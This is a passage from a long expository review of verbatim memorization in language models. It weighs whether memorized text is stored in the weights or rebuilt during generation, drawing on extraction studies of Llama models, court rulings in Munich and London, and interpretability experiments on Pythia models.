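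| Model | Book | At least 1% chance | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

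Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the exact words of *Harry Potter* but not those of *Sandman Slim*, so fluent English and familiarity with fantasy novels are not enough for verbatim recall. Being a better model in general than Llama 1 65B doesn't explain its higher score on *Harry Potter* either, because its score on *Sandman Slim* did not improve. The difference must have something to do with the particular book, most likely the number of copies and quotations in the training text.

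In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, two members of the team, Lemley and Cooper (2026), gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a novel it was trained on but can't reproduce verbatim. The model continued with a hard-boiled monologue by a narrator called James Stark, known to his friends as Sandman Slim. Neither name was in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the novel, but the sentences were not from the book. Bartlett's readers similarly kept the gist of "The War of the Ghosts" but supplied their own words.

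Cooper and colleagues also checked how often their method reports memorization where none is possible. They ran it on Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, using *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only passages it could reproduce were famous quotations found across the web, such as verses from the King James Bible. They then tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of some 62,000 passages in one of these novels had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated, far below the extraction threshold of 1 in 1,000.

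A sequel is a harder test, because the model may already know the characters and the author's style from earlier books. Lemley and Cooper report probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶ for such closely matched texts published after training. Neither check is as good as a control model, since each changes either the model or the book. But a gap of at least thirteen orders of magnitude makes it hard to believe that general ability explains the recall of *Harry Potter*.

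Llama 3.1 70B can also reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* without the 50-token prefixes, which arguably give the model half of the book. Cooper and colleagues gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and kept no more than the latest 3,000 as input, so the input soon consisted entirely of the model's own output. The only other help was the next chapter number, which the program inserted at the ends of chapters because the model tended to stop there. The result scored 0.992 against the 304-page book on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

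Most of the differences were in formatting, but the output also had American spellings where the Books3 copy has British ones. The model may have learned the text from American copies, or it may have changed "mum" to "mom" while generating it. Cooper and colleagues stress that *Harry Potter* is an extreme case, but the same code also produced hundreds of pages of *1984* almost word for word. In 2026 Ahmed and colleagues extracted large parts of copyrighted books nearly verbatim from several developers' commercial models. All these figures probably underestimate memorization, because exact-match tests miss near-verbatim recall.

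### Strings that nothing predicts

Readers can guess many of the words in a novel, so a model that reproduces a passage may have worked some of them out. Random strings rule this out. Programmers label files and database records with identifiers of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, with hyphens in fixed places. In the most common kind, a computer picks nearly all the characters at random. A model can learn where the hyphens go and which 16 characters are possible, but it can't use the format to predict the random characters. A guess at the whole identifier would be right about once in 5 × 10³⁶ tries. The secret keys that programs use as passwords are equally unpredictable.

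In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered identifiers of this kind from GPT-2, along with contact details and pieces of computer code. Some of the recovered examples appeared in only one training document. Rhyme, metre, meaning and grammar don't help predict such an identifier, so the weights must have held nearly all the information in it. These identifiers are a clearer example of this than the altered words in Moore's limericks.

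These cases prove that a language model can learn an arbitrary sequence, but it may not learn novels in the same way. An identifier is a few dozen characters long, while a novel has hundreds of thousands, most of them much easier to predict. Training might store every character of the identifier in the weights, because no method that uses less capacity would reproduce it, while the model predicts most of the novel from its general knowledge of English.

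### Is a model a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann make the storage argument in legal terms and conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. American copyright law defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie* is a copy, and so is a computer drive that holds the film in another format and at a lower resolution. On this definition, an object is a copy if someone can get enough of the work back out of it.

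By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training text if someone can, by any means, reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text. This would cover a passage that the model rebuilds as well as one that it reads out. By "the files are in the computer", they mean that the text can be recovered, and they leave open how the model arranges it. They don't think this technical fact settles the legal question. A court could decide that the model is an infringing copy, or that the copy inside it is fair use, which American law permits without the owner's consent.

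The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this line of reasoning when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI. He wrote that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted the length into binary and then into English, you could find the day's lead article in it, and he asked whether the *Times* should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that anyone can find any text in a toothpick this way, because the person who chooses the measurement supplies all the information. A model, by contrast, can produce only some texts, however clever the prompt. They add that ChatGPT once reproduced a biography of the fantasy author Holly Black nearly word for word in reply to an unrelated prompt.

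The reply works against the toothpick example, but a prompt can supply only part of the information. Lemley and Cooper judge such cases by how easily a work can be extracted. They point out that Microsoft Word can produce every *Harry Potter* novel, but only if someone types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the books. Llama 3.1 70B can produce the first book from a prompt of only a few words, and it produces the same text each time. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy, or at least near-perfect blueprints for making one. They see no sign that it contains a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they couldn't extract at all.

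The hardest cases for Lemley and Cooper are works that take hundreds or thousands of tries to extract. If one output in a thousand matches a book, the other 999 were surely not stored in the weights, so it seems odd to say that the matching one was. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that in such cases the model holds a set of ingredients, and that no copy exists until someone generates the text. This is close to the reconstruction view, although both insist that the weights encode memorized text.

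They also mention a problem with using ease of extraction as the test. A passage with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sampled may still be far more probable than any alternative, and beam search will then return it on the first try. The same weights would count as holding a copy under one decoding method and only the ingredients for one under another. Ease of extraction may be a sensible test for judges, who have to decide what harm a product can do, but it is an unreliable test of what training left in the weights because the result depends partly on the decoding program.

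### What the companies say

OpenAI told a German court that its models do not store or copy specific training data. It said that the weights reflect relationships and patterns learned from the whole of the training text. Probabilities for particular words arise only when the model processes a user's input, so, OpenAI argued, each output is newly generated. It also said that researchers use "memorization" only to mean outputs that match training text. Anthropic likewise wrote of "statistical correlations" when music publishers sued it over song lyrics.

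These descriptions don't contradict the storage argument as much as the companies suggest. A pattern can be as general as English word order or as specific as the first page of one novel, and Cooper and colleagues found patterns of the specific kind. OpenAI also told the court that it could not rule out outputs that match training text, because nobody can undo the training or make a model unlearn a particular text. This difficulty suggests that training does leave something specific behind.

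Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also described his company's product in terms closer to storage, saying in 2022 that the company had "squished" two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to hold a picture. Most of the images therefore can't be recovered from the file, although a few could take up much more space than the average.

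### Two rulings

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. The Munich case was about the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had asked ChatGPT plain questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" without web search. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave the lyrics with some changes. The songs had been in the training text.

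LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), largely upholds GEMA's claims. Its reasoning is a brief version of the storage argument. The court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics. According to *LG München*, a summary by the accounting firm PwC, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

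German law treats a work as reproduced if someone fixes it in a physical form that lets people perceive it, even indirectly. The court held that a text broken up into parameters is still fixed as long as those parameters are in the model, so GEMA did not have to point to a separate record of each song. According to the law firm CMS, the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers copying to assemble the training text but did not cover the memorized lyrics in the trained model.

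The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the errors in the outputs. GEMA argued that the models contained the lyrics complete and unchanged, and that the random choice of tokens had introduced the mistakes. OpenAI replied that such inconsistent outputs could not prove that any text was fixed in the model. Greedy decoding can help here because it removes the random choice, leaving only errors that come from the model's ranking of the tokens. But even a perfect output would not show whether the model had retrieved the lyrics or reconstructed them.

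The case is under appeal at Munich's higher regional court, and legal scholars are divided. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds the reasoning convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that the parameters don't represent any particular work. Peukert is right that nobody has shown which parameters belong to which song, but according to the court, German law doesn't require this.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from descriptions. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the court noted that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

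The London court's reasoning fits a typical image, which gets only a byte or two of space because the model was trained on billions. It fits the photograph Carlini described much less well, since Stable Diffusion output that picture. An average can hide such exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, recalls under 1% of Books3 but nearly all of *1984*. The Munich court considered nine specific texts and outputs that resembled them, while the London court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. Both courts could be right about the models in front of them, though they also disagree about how much the form of storage matters.

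### Present, but in what form?

The storage argument establishes that the weights contain information specific to the passage, but not how they hold it. Its three steps, given at the start of this section, would apply equally well to very different ways of holding that information. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that even the people who build models usually can't say where a piece of information is or how the model encodes it.

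Suppose a computer already has a program that predicts the next word. One way to save a novel on it is to store the full text. Another is to run the program through the novel and store only the places where its prediction is wrong, along with the correct words. The second file is shorter and can't be read as a book, but the program can use it to restore every word. The novel's wording can't be worked out from general English, and nobody supplies the book when the computer prints it, so in both cases the missing information must be on the disk, even though only the first file contains the novel as a sequence.

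Compression programs can use a language model to shorten text, using few bits for words the model predicts well and more for words it doesn't. The weights might similarly store a passage as a set of corrections to the model's ordinary predictions. The size of those corrections would be measured in bits. If they are small, the model recites the passage mostly by using abilities that it applies to all text, even though the argument that the passage is stored in the weights is sound.

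Haviv and colleagues (2026) make a related objection, which Lemley and Cooper discuss. Researchers can train a system to turn brain scans into pictures of what a person is looking at. The scan contains information about the picture, but the picture appears only after the system interprets the scan. Haviv and colleagues argue that prompts and prior knowledge play a similar part when a model recites a text, so the recital doesn't prove that the text is in the weights. Lemley and Cooper reply that a model generates the text itself, without a separate system to do the interpreting, and that the tests on unseen books rule out the prompt as the source.

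That explains where the information comes from. The model could still be using its knowledge of English, which is also in the weights, to interpret the specific traces and fill in what they leave out. The tests on unseen books show that general ability fails without those traces, but they don't measure how much it contributes when the traces are present.

When a whole *Harry Potter* novel was recovered from a model, each stretch of text led to the next, as Rubin's chain of phrases would predict. But the model was given up to 3,000 tokens of preceding text, so it could also have used the scene, the speakers and the style as cues. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the model reads out a stored sequence either. Some researchers have removed these cues by training a model on shuffled words.

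Many books can be extracted only in parts, which counts against the idea that the weights hold each book as a unit. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some passages could not be extracted even with 800-token prefixes. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Both views can explain why a longer prefix helps. An extraction test records only the output and its probability, which would be the same whether a dedicated mechanism retrieved the words or the model produced them like any other sentence.

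## The view that the passage is rebuilt as it is generated

On the reconstruction view, the weights need to determine only the words of a recited passage that grammar, topic and format leave open. After "were perfectly normal, thank you very", nearly any English text continues with "much", so a language model can predict that word without having trained on *Harry Potter*. But a sentence about a perfectly normal couple could continue in many ways after "normal", and only the novel's wording makes "thank" the right one.

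This could greatly reduce what the weights must hold. On book excerpts it had been trained on only once, Xu and colleagues' model had already narrowed the next token to about 16 plausible options at each step. To recite such an excerpt, it needs only enough extra information to pick the right option, though it needs this at most of the steps.

If this view is right, a model should memorize ordinary prose more easily than scrambled words. It should also produce many of the words it recites using parts of the network that do the same work for other text. Researchers have tested both predictions.

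### The comparison with oral singers

*An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) pairs passages from Albert Lord's book on epic singers with comments on language models. Varshney describes a singer's formula as a quick way to keep the meaning, sound fluent and fit the metre all at once, with no time to revise. A language model also produces its text in one pass, under constraints it learned from examples rather than explicit rules.

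Lord noted that a singer who can't remember a phrase makes one on the pattern of others, and that the result may be identical to a phrase the singer once learned. A word-for-word match therefore doesn't prove that the singer remembered the words.

However, Varshney offers an analogy and no experiment. A formula is only a few words long, and Lord's singers had no fixed text to repeat, whereas a language model trains on fixed texts. The comparison explains how a short phrase can be both rebuilt and identical to the original, but not how Llama 3.1 70B reproduces 300 pages of a novel.

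### Adding new passages to a model's training

The main experimental case for reconstruction comes from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) by Huang, Yang and Potts, the Stanford AI Lab researchers who tested the list of medical abbreviations.

Huang and colleagues collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each, all published after EleutherAI finished assembling the Pile. The passages came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, quotations from novels, and code in three new programming languages. None shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order.

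They then trained a Pythia model further in two separate runs, both starting from the same saved copy. One run used the original training text, and the other used the same text with a few of the new passages inserted at regular intervals, for example once in every 50,000 training examples. The first run produced a control model, which differed from the second model only in not having been trained on those passages. To measure recall, Huang and colleagues gave a model prefixes of 8 to 64 tokens from all parts of a passage and recorded the longest stretch that it continued correctly, up to 64 tokens.

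After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-weight model, trained on batches of 128 sequences, could recite at best about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. These figures overstate the effect of one exposure in Pythia's original training, where each update averaged over about seventy times as many tokens, so any one passage had far less influence, and the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training moves the weights) was about half as large. Huang and colleagues conclude that models smaller than this are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure. GPT-2 recited identifiers that appeared in only one training document, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion, since one document can repeat the same string many times.

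Yet models do recite some passages that seem to occur only once or twice in their training text. Huang and colleagues sorted a sample of these by hand and found four explanations. In 54% of cases, the passage followed a template and the prompt already contained the variable part, as when a line of code reuses a name from the line before. Another 21% had near-copies in the training text, which a search for exact matches had missed because they differed in spacing, punctuation or a few words. In 17%, the text continued a pattern, such as a table in which each row adds one to the numbers above. The remaining 8%, including the medical list, combined common phrases in an order that the prompt made clear. In such cases, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already produce the passage or something very close.

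These are real reconstructions, but mostly of easy text, and they don't show that a model recites distinctive prose in the same way.

### Better models memorize more

Huang and colleagues next inserted the passages at three points in Pythia's training, after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 updates. When the passages were inserted later, the model could recite longer stretches of them after the same number of exposures. Of the two models tested, the one with 2.8 billion weights recited more after 20 exposures than the one with 160 million weights did after 40. We would expect these results if passages are reconstructed, because a model that already predicts English well has less to learn about a new English passage.

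Shuffled passages were harder to memorize than the originals in all but one of the comparisons at the lower insertion rate. Losing structure also reduced recall in Wallace and Rubin's ballad experiment.

The storage view can explain the same result. If the weights store a passage as corrections to the model's predictions, scrambled words need many more corrections than ordinary prose, and these would take more training. The comparison does rule out a model that stores every token separately, without using its predictions, since such a model would need the same amount of training for both versions.

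The models also memorized a good deal of the shuffled text. Later copies of the model did better on it than earlier ones, and the gap between shuffled and ordinary passages narrowed when the passages were inserted more often. Nearly all the information about token order must be in the weights, as with the random identifiers that GPT-2 reproduced. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may have a general method for retaining arbitrary sequences, perhaps learned from web addresses and random identifiers, as well as methods that work only for natural language.

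### Which recited words depend on the prefix

The experiments so far measure only how much a model recites. To find out how it recites, Huang and colleagues changed the model's internal states while it was reciting. Their first experiment tests whether the prefix gives the model everything it needs for the whole continuation.

1. They run the model on a prefix that starts a recital and let it produce some of the memorized words.
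2. They choose one token of the prefix and one layer, and replace the residual stream there with the one that the model computes at the same place for a random text from the Pile.
3. They check whether the next token is still the memorized one.
4. They repeat this with other random texts and at every position and layer of the prefix.

If replacements at some place in the prefix usually change the next token, that token depends on the prefix. In the *Harry Potter* sentence, "thank" depends on the opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", while "much" changes only if the experimenters replace "thank" or "very".

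Across 50 of the inserted passages, the share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. Many of the other dependencies were grammatical, such as an object's dependence on its verb or a closing bracket's on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rare words. Most dependencies ran through the middle layers, where the residual stream tends to represent features such as "a character from *Harry Potter*" and not just a particular name. Huang and colleagues conclude that no state in the prefix encodes the whole passage. They suggest that the model may memorize information about some tokens and fill in the rest by ordinary prediction.

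This is good evidence against one kind of storage, in which the prefix makes the model retrieve the entire passage at once and then output it. It is much weaker evidence against a chain like Rubin's, in which words far into the text also stop depending on the opening. A model that had stored such a chain would give the same result, because the experiment doesn't change the words already recited. The method can also miss information that the model holds in several places, because it disturbs only one place at a time.

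The grammatical dependencies are harder to explain by a chain alone. A closing bracket that depends on an opening bracket many words earlier seems to come from a mechanism that handles brackets in all text. But this applies only to particular tokens, and "much" after "thank you very" is very easy to predict.

### Moving states between two models

In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues used the control model to separate general ability from what training on the passage added. They ran the experiment on two versions of the 160-million-weight model and examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that the trained version could recite.

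The control model, which had never trained on the passages, still produced the memorized token in about a quarter of cases. General ability was therefore enough to produce those tokens given the preceding words. The figure may well be higher for ordinary prose, because the sample included shuffled passages.

The control therefore got about three quarters of the tokens wrong. General ability may have helped with these too, since the control failed whether it ranked the correct token second or ten-thousandth. But the model could not have recited the passages unless something specific to them had turned each of these failures into a success.

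For these remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues ran the control on the same prefix and replaced some of its internal states with the trained model's. When they replaced the residual stream after the last layer, the control produced the memorized token 85% of the time. The two models' states were therefore compatible, which is plausible because both started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost the same text.

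The next question was whether the control's own weights could do the work of the trained model's. For each MLP layer, the experiment compares three conditions:

- **Baseline.** The control receives the trained model's states from around the MLP layer, but its MLP layer still works on its own input.
- **Input.** The control's MLP layer also receives the trained model's input, and processes it with the control's weights.
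- **Output.** The control receives the finished output of the trained model's MLP layer.

The share of the layer's effect that the control's weights can reproduce is

R = (input − baseline) ÷ (output − baseline)

where each term is the percentage of cases in which the control produces the memorized token. Suppose these are 10% at baseline, 40% with the transferred input and 60% with the transferred output. Then R is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Huang and colleagues made the same comparison for attention.

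R was above 50% for most layers, but only around 30% for two MLP layers and two attention layers, all in the lower part of the network. Huang and colleagues think these four layers probably store information about the passages. Even there, the control's weights could perform part of the layers' function, so cutting out the layers would remove more than the memorized text.

The transferred states also didn't help the control for long. With them, it often produced the next memorized token, and sometimes the next two, but success fell to almost zero by the fourth. To go on reciting, the control would have needed something from the trained model's weights at each new token. This would be true whether the model rebuilds the passage step by step or stores it as a chain of small steps.

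*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, takes the experiment to show that over half of the successful interventions rely only on general components. That conclusion is too strong, because the control's weights reproduced the token only after receiving an input from a model that had memorized the passage. Recall can use general components and still depend on stored content. Similarly, a record player uses the same motor and loudspeaker for every record, and another player of the same make would work as well, but the music is stored on the record.

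R is also measured one layer at a time. If the information about a passage were spread thinly over all the layers, replacing any one of them would do little harm, but replacing them all would stop the model from reciting the passage. The control model is in effect the model with every layer replaced, and it doesn't recite the passage. An R of over 50% in most layers therefore doesn't mean that general ability accounts for over half of the recall. Huang and colleagues' main conclusion, that verbatim recall and general ability are hard to separate, is better supported. Their finding that unlearning methods often leave the text recoverable also supports it.

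A simpler experiment gives some idea of which weights have to change for a model to memorize a passage. Huang and colleagues inserted the passages again but trained only some of the weights. With the attention heads frozen and one insertion in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80% as many as when all its weights could change. With one insertion in every 50,000, it could not memorize a passage by changing the MLP layers alone or the attention heads alone.

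The attention that the model had already learned for ordinary text was thus largely good enough for reciting new text that appeared often enough. The MLP layers had to change, and training must have stored some information about the passages in them. This is consistent with both reconstruction that uses stored details and storage in the MLP layers that general machinery reads.

### Completing text that is not in the training data

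If models rebuild text, they should sometimes produce passages that developers removed from their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for about 152,000 documents. Liu and colleagues then removed these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

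The new model still completed 40% of the removed sequences. In stricter versions of the test, Liu and colleagues also removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences.

| Text removed | Share of training text left | Removed sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
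| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Most of what remained after the mildest filter was website boilerplate and well-known text, including part of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other web pages quote the amendment with a word missing or a different capital letter, so a filter for exact copies does not remove them. Liu and colleagues found close matches for every one of a few randomly chosen examples.

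Most of what remained after the strictest filter was patterns, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. One example lists the first American presidents with their terms of office, and the model correctly continued with Jefferson and Madison. The dates don't follow a pattern, but they appear in many texts in other forms, so the model could have put the list together from facts and a format, much as a person would.

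The strongest evidence is in the third row of the table. Liu and colleagues removed less than 2% of the training text, which can hardly have affected the model's general command of English, and 97% of the verbatim completions disappeared. So for nearly all the sequences, the model needed related text in its training data as well as general ability. Liu and colleagues also found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model completes a passage that is neither a recognizable pattern nor close to something it trained on. The result rules out reconstruction from general knowledge alone, but the model could still be combining general knowledge with details of the particular text.

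In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of sequences that did not appear verbatim in its training text. The larger body of text may have contained more near-duplicates. Both studies used short continuations, and the openings of web pages contain a lot of boilerplate, so the studies' percentages don't apply to pages from a novel.

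In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make models recite a text by training them on damaged copies of it. They chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and used them to further train existing models with between half a billion and nine billion weights.

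Breaking the text into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. Replacing half of the tokens at random, in different places each time, led even the smallest model to recite the original word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also usually worked. Larger models generally did better under the same conditions.

No single damaged copy contained the full text, so the models must have combined the copies. But together the copies contained every word many times, and Liu and colleagues needed the full text to make them. The experiment shows that training can assemble a sequence from fragments. The weights might still hold the assembled text as a sequence, because how a text got into the weights doesn't determine how the model later produces it.

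### Recall assembled from near-duplicates

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-duplicate adds to a model's memory of a text. They continued training four models, each with roughly one to three billion weights, on data that included made-up passages of 100 tokens. Each passage appeared once in its original form, along with several altered copies. From the probabilities that the model then gave to the original, they calculated how well one could tell that it had been in the training text. They expressed the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one, so a value of 0.5 means that two altered copies add as much as one exact copy.

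With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, a copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, depending on the model. With half replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. The table gives more results for one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the copy | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| A random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced by likely alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced by random tokens | 0.54 |
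| 15 tokens replaced by random tokens | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

When Shilov and colleagues instead scattered the same 20-token pieces separately through the training text, the pieces were worth only 0.48. The models trained on the insertions had therefore learned connections across the inserted tokens and not just the pieces themselves.

This is a kind of assembly, but the model does not rebuild the passage from its meaning. A paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording, added less to memorization than a copy with 15 tokens replaced by nonsense. The paraphrases that helped most were those that happened to reuse the most words. Shilov and colleagues describe this memory as mostly syntactic, meaning that it depends on the tokens the copies share.

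Huang and colleagues, by contrast, emphasize abstract features in the middle layers. Both findings can be true, since Huang and colleagues studied what triggers a recital and Shilov and colleagues studied what training adds to it. But the finding from Shilov and colleagues limits the reconstruction view, because however the model gets started on a passage, it seems to need evidence of the actual words to reproduce them.

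Near-duplicates are also common. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large training dataset from which near-identical documents had already been removed. They estimate that each sequence has about 4,000 further copies that differ by no more than 14 edits, and over 20,000 that differ by up to 50. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, share almost the same wording with different names and details. A count of exact copies can therefore greatly understate how often a model has been trained on a passage or something close to it, and a text that appears to occur once may have thousands of near-copies in the training data.

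### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models that were small even for their time. Huang and colleagues moved states only between models with 160 million weights, but they repeated the prefix experiment on 50 sequences from the Pile that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia reproduces verbatim, and found the same pattern. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning than theirs did.

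Later researchers have mostly accepted that recall and general ability are entangled. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as spread over many triggers in the text, with the model's language ability supplying the rest. It also cites a contrary result by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers while largely preserving the model's performance. That should be difficult if recall uses the same parts of the model as its other abilities. *Position* still reports "significant and very basic gaps" in what researchers know about memorization during training.

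*Apertus* (2025) provides a different kind of test. It describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained with a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens when calculating updates. The models still read these tokens but are not trained to predict them. The method is designed to omit the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, so a model can only supply them from general ability. If general ability could reliably fill such gaps, the method would do little to prevent recall.

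The Apertus developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, at different rates. Recall stayed at the level expected without memorization, regardless of how often a passage had appeared or how long a prefix the models received. By contrast, the eight-billion-weight model that Xu and colleagues trained on book excerpts could recite thousands of tokens after 128 exposures. Part of the difference may be dilution, since the Apertus models trained on more than ten trillion tokens and recall depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data. But Liu and colleagues' smallest model recited a text from copies with half the words missing, because each word was present in some copies. When the same words are missing every time, even a 70-billion-weight model apparently can't guess them well enough to keep reciting.

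## The view that memorized passages are of different kinds

On a third view, the question of whether verbatim recall is stored or reconstructed has no single answer, because models reproduce different passages in different ways. GPT-2 XL could continue a price list in steps of ten without having memorized it, but GPT-2 must have memorized a random identifier to reproduce it. The output alone doesn't show how the model produced it, so researchers have sorted passages by using the number of copies in the training text, patterns in the wording and the model's internal states.

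### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the 32-extractable passages of Pythia models trained on the Pile without near-duplicates. They named their three classes after everyday descriptions of human memory. People recite a quotation they have heard many times, reconstruct a text from its general pattern, and occasionally recollect something they met only once. For the models, the rules apply in this order:

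1. **Recitation.** The passage has at least six copies in the training text.
2. **Reconstruction.** It has fewer copies, but it repeats a short sequence or contains numbers that rise in equal steps.
3. **Recollection.** It fits neither of the other rules.

Bible verses, software licences and web-page boilerplate make up much of the recited text. The reconstructed passages include the numbers from 181 to 202 and a list of Turkish football seasons. The recollected ones include a New Testament passage with four copies and part of a legal opinion with five.

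The threshold of six copies comes from perplexity, which is usually lower for passages that a model has memorized. Prashanth and colleagues grouped passages by number of copies and compared the perplexities of memorized and other passages within each group. In the 12-billion-weight model, the perplexities differed most at six copies. Among heavily copied passages the two hardly differed, so perplexity didn't indicate which passages the model could recite. The peak is a reasonable place to set the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model recalls a passage with five copies differently from one with seven.

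If the classes are real, the factors that favour recall should differ between them. To test this, Prashanth and colleagues trained logistic regressions, which estimate a probability from a weighted sum of features, to predict whether a model had memorized a passage. The features included the number of copies, how common the tokens were, how far the text could be compressed, and perplexity. One predictor used a single regression for all passages, and another used a separate regression for each of the three classes. Because three regressions can fit data more closely than one, a third predictor also used three regressions but divided the passages at cut-offs found by a computer search.

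The three-class predictor was more accurate than the other two, and its probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. Moving the threshold from six copies to two or eleven did not generally improve it. However, the search covered only a few cut-offs for each feature and may have missed a better division. The predictor also did poorly on recollection, where many of the passages it classed as memorized were not.

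Further copies made rare passages more likely to be memorized but had little effect on passages that already had six. Rare passages were also less likely to be memorized if they contained rare tokens. This suggests that recollection depends partly on ordinary prediction, which is least accurate on rare tokens.

Recollection grew fastest with model size:

| Class | Memorized by the 70-million-weight model | Memorized by the 12-billion-weight model | Increase |
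|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Even the smallest model could continue most of the simple patterns, so larger models could improve only a little on these. Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection rose from 4.49% of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, but their counts give 13.3% for the largest.

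The error also affects one of their conclusions. They report that reconstruction rose from 3.01% to 4.10% of memorized passages near the end of the largest model's training, and suggest that this was because the model had learned to generalize more complex templates. But the final share calculated from the counts is 2.9%, so the share did not rise.

### Guessing and recall

If the three classes reflect different mechanisms, the model's attention should differ between them. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested this in *Guess or Recall?*. At each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. The weights for a 64-token passage form a triangular grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Repeated wording appears as a diagonal line because each word in the repetition attends strongly to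 its earlier counterpart.

Dentan and colleagues merged the grids of all heads in each layer, leaving 36 grids per passage for the 12-billion-weight Pythia. They trained convolutional neural networks, a type of program often used to recognize images, to identify a passage's class from its grids. They limited each classifier to 4,000 training examples per class so that it would pick up only conspicuous differences.

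They tried 54 ways of dividing the passages, always with a separate class for passages the model had not memorized. They judged each division by the lowest F1 score among its classes. The F1 score combines the share of a class's passages that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns a passage to that class.

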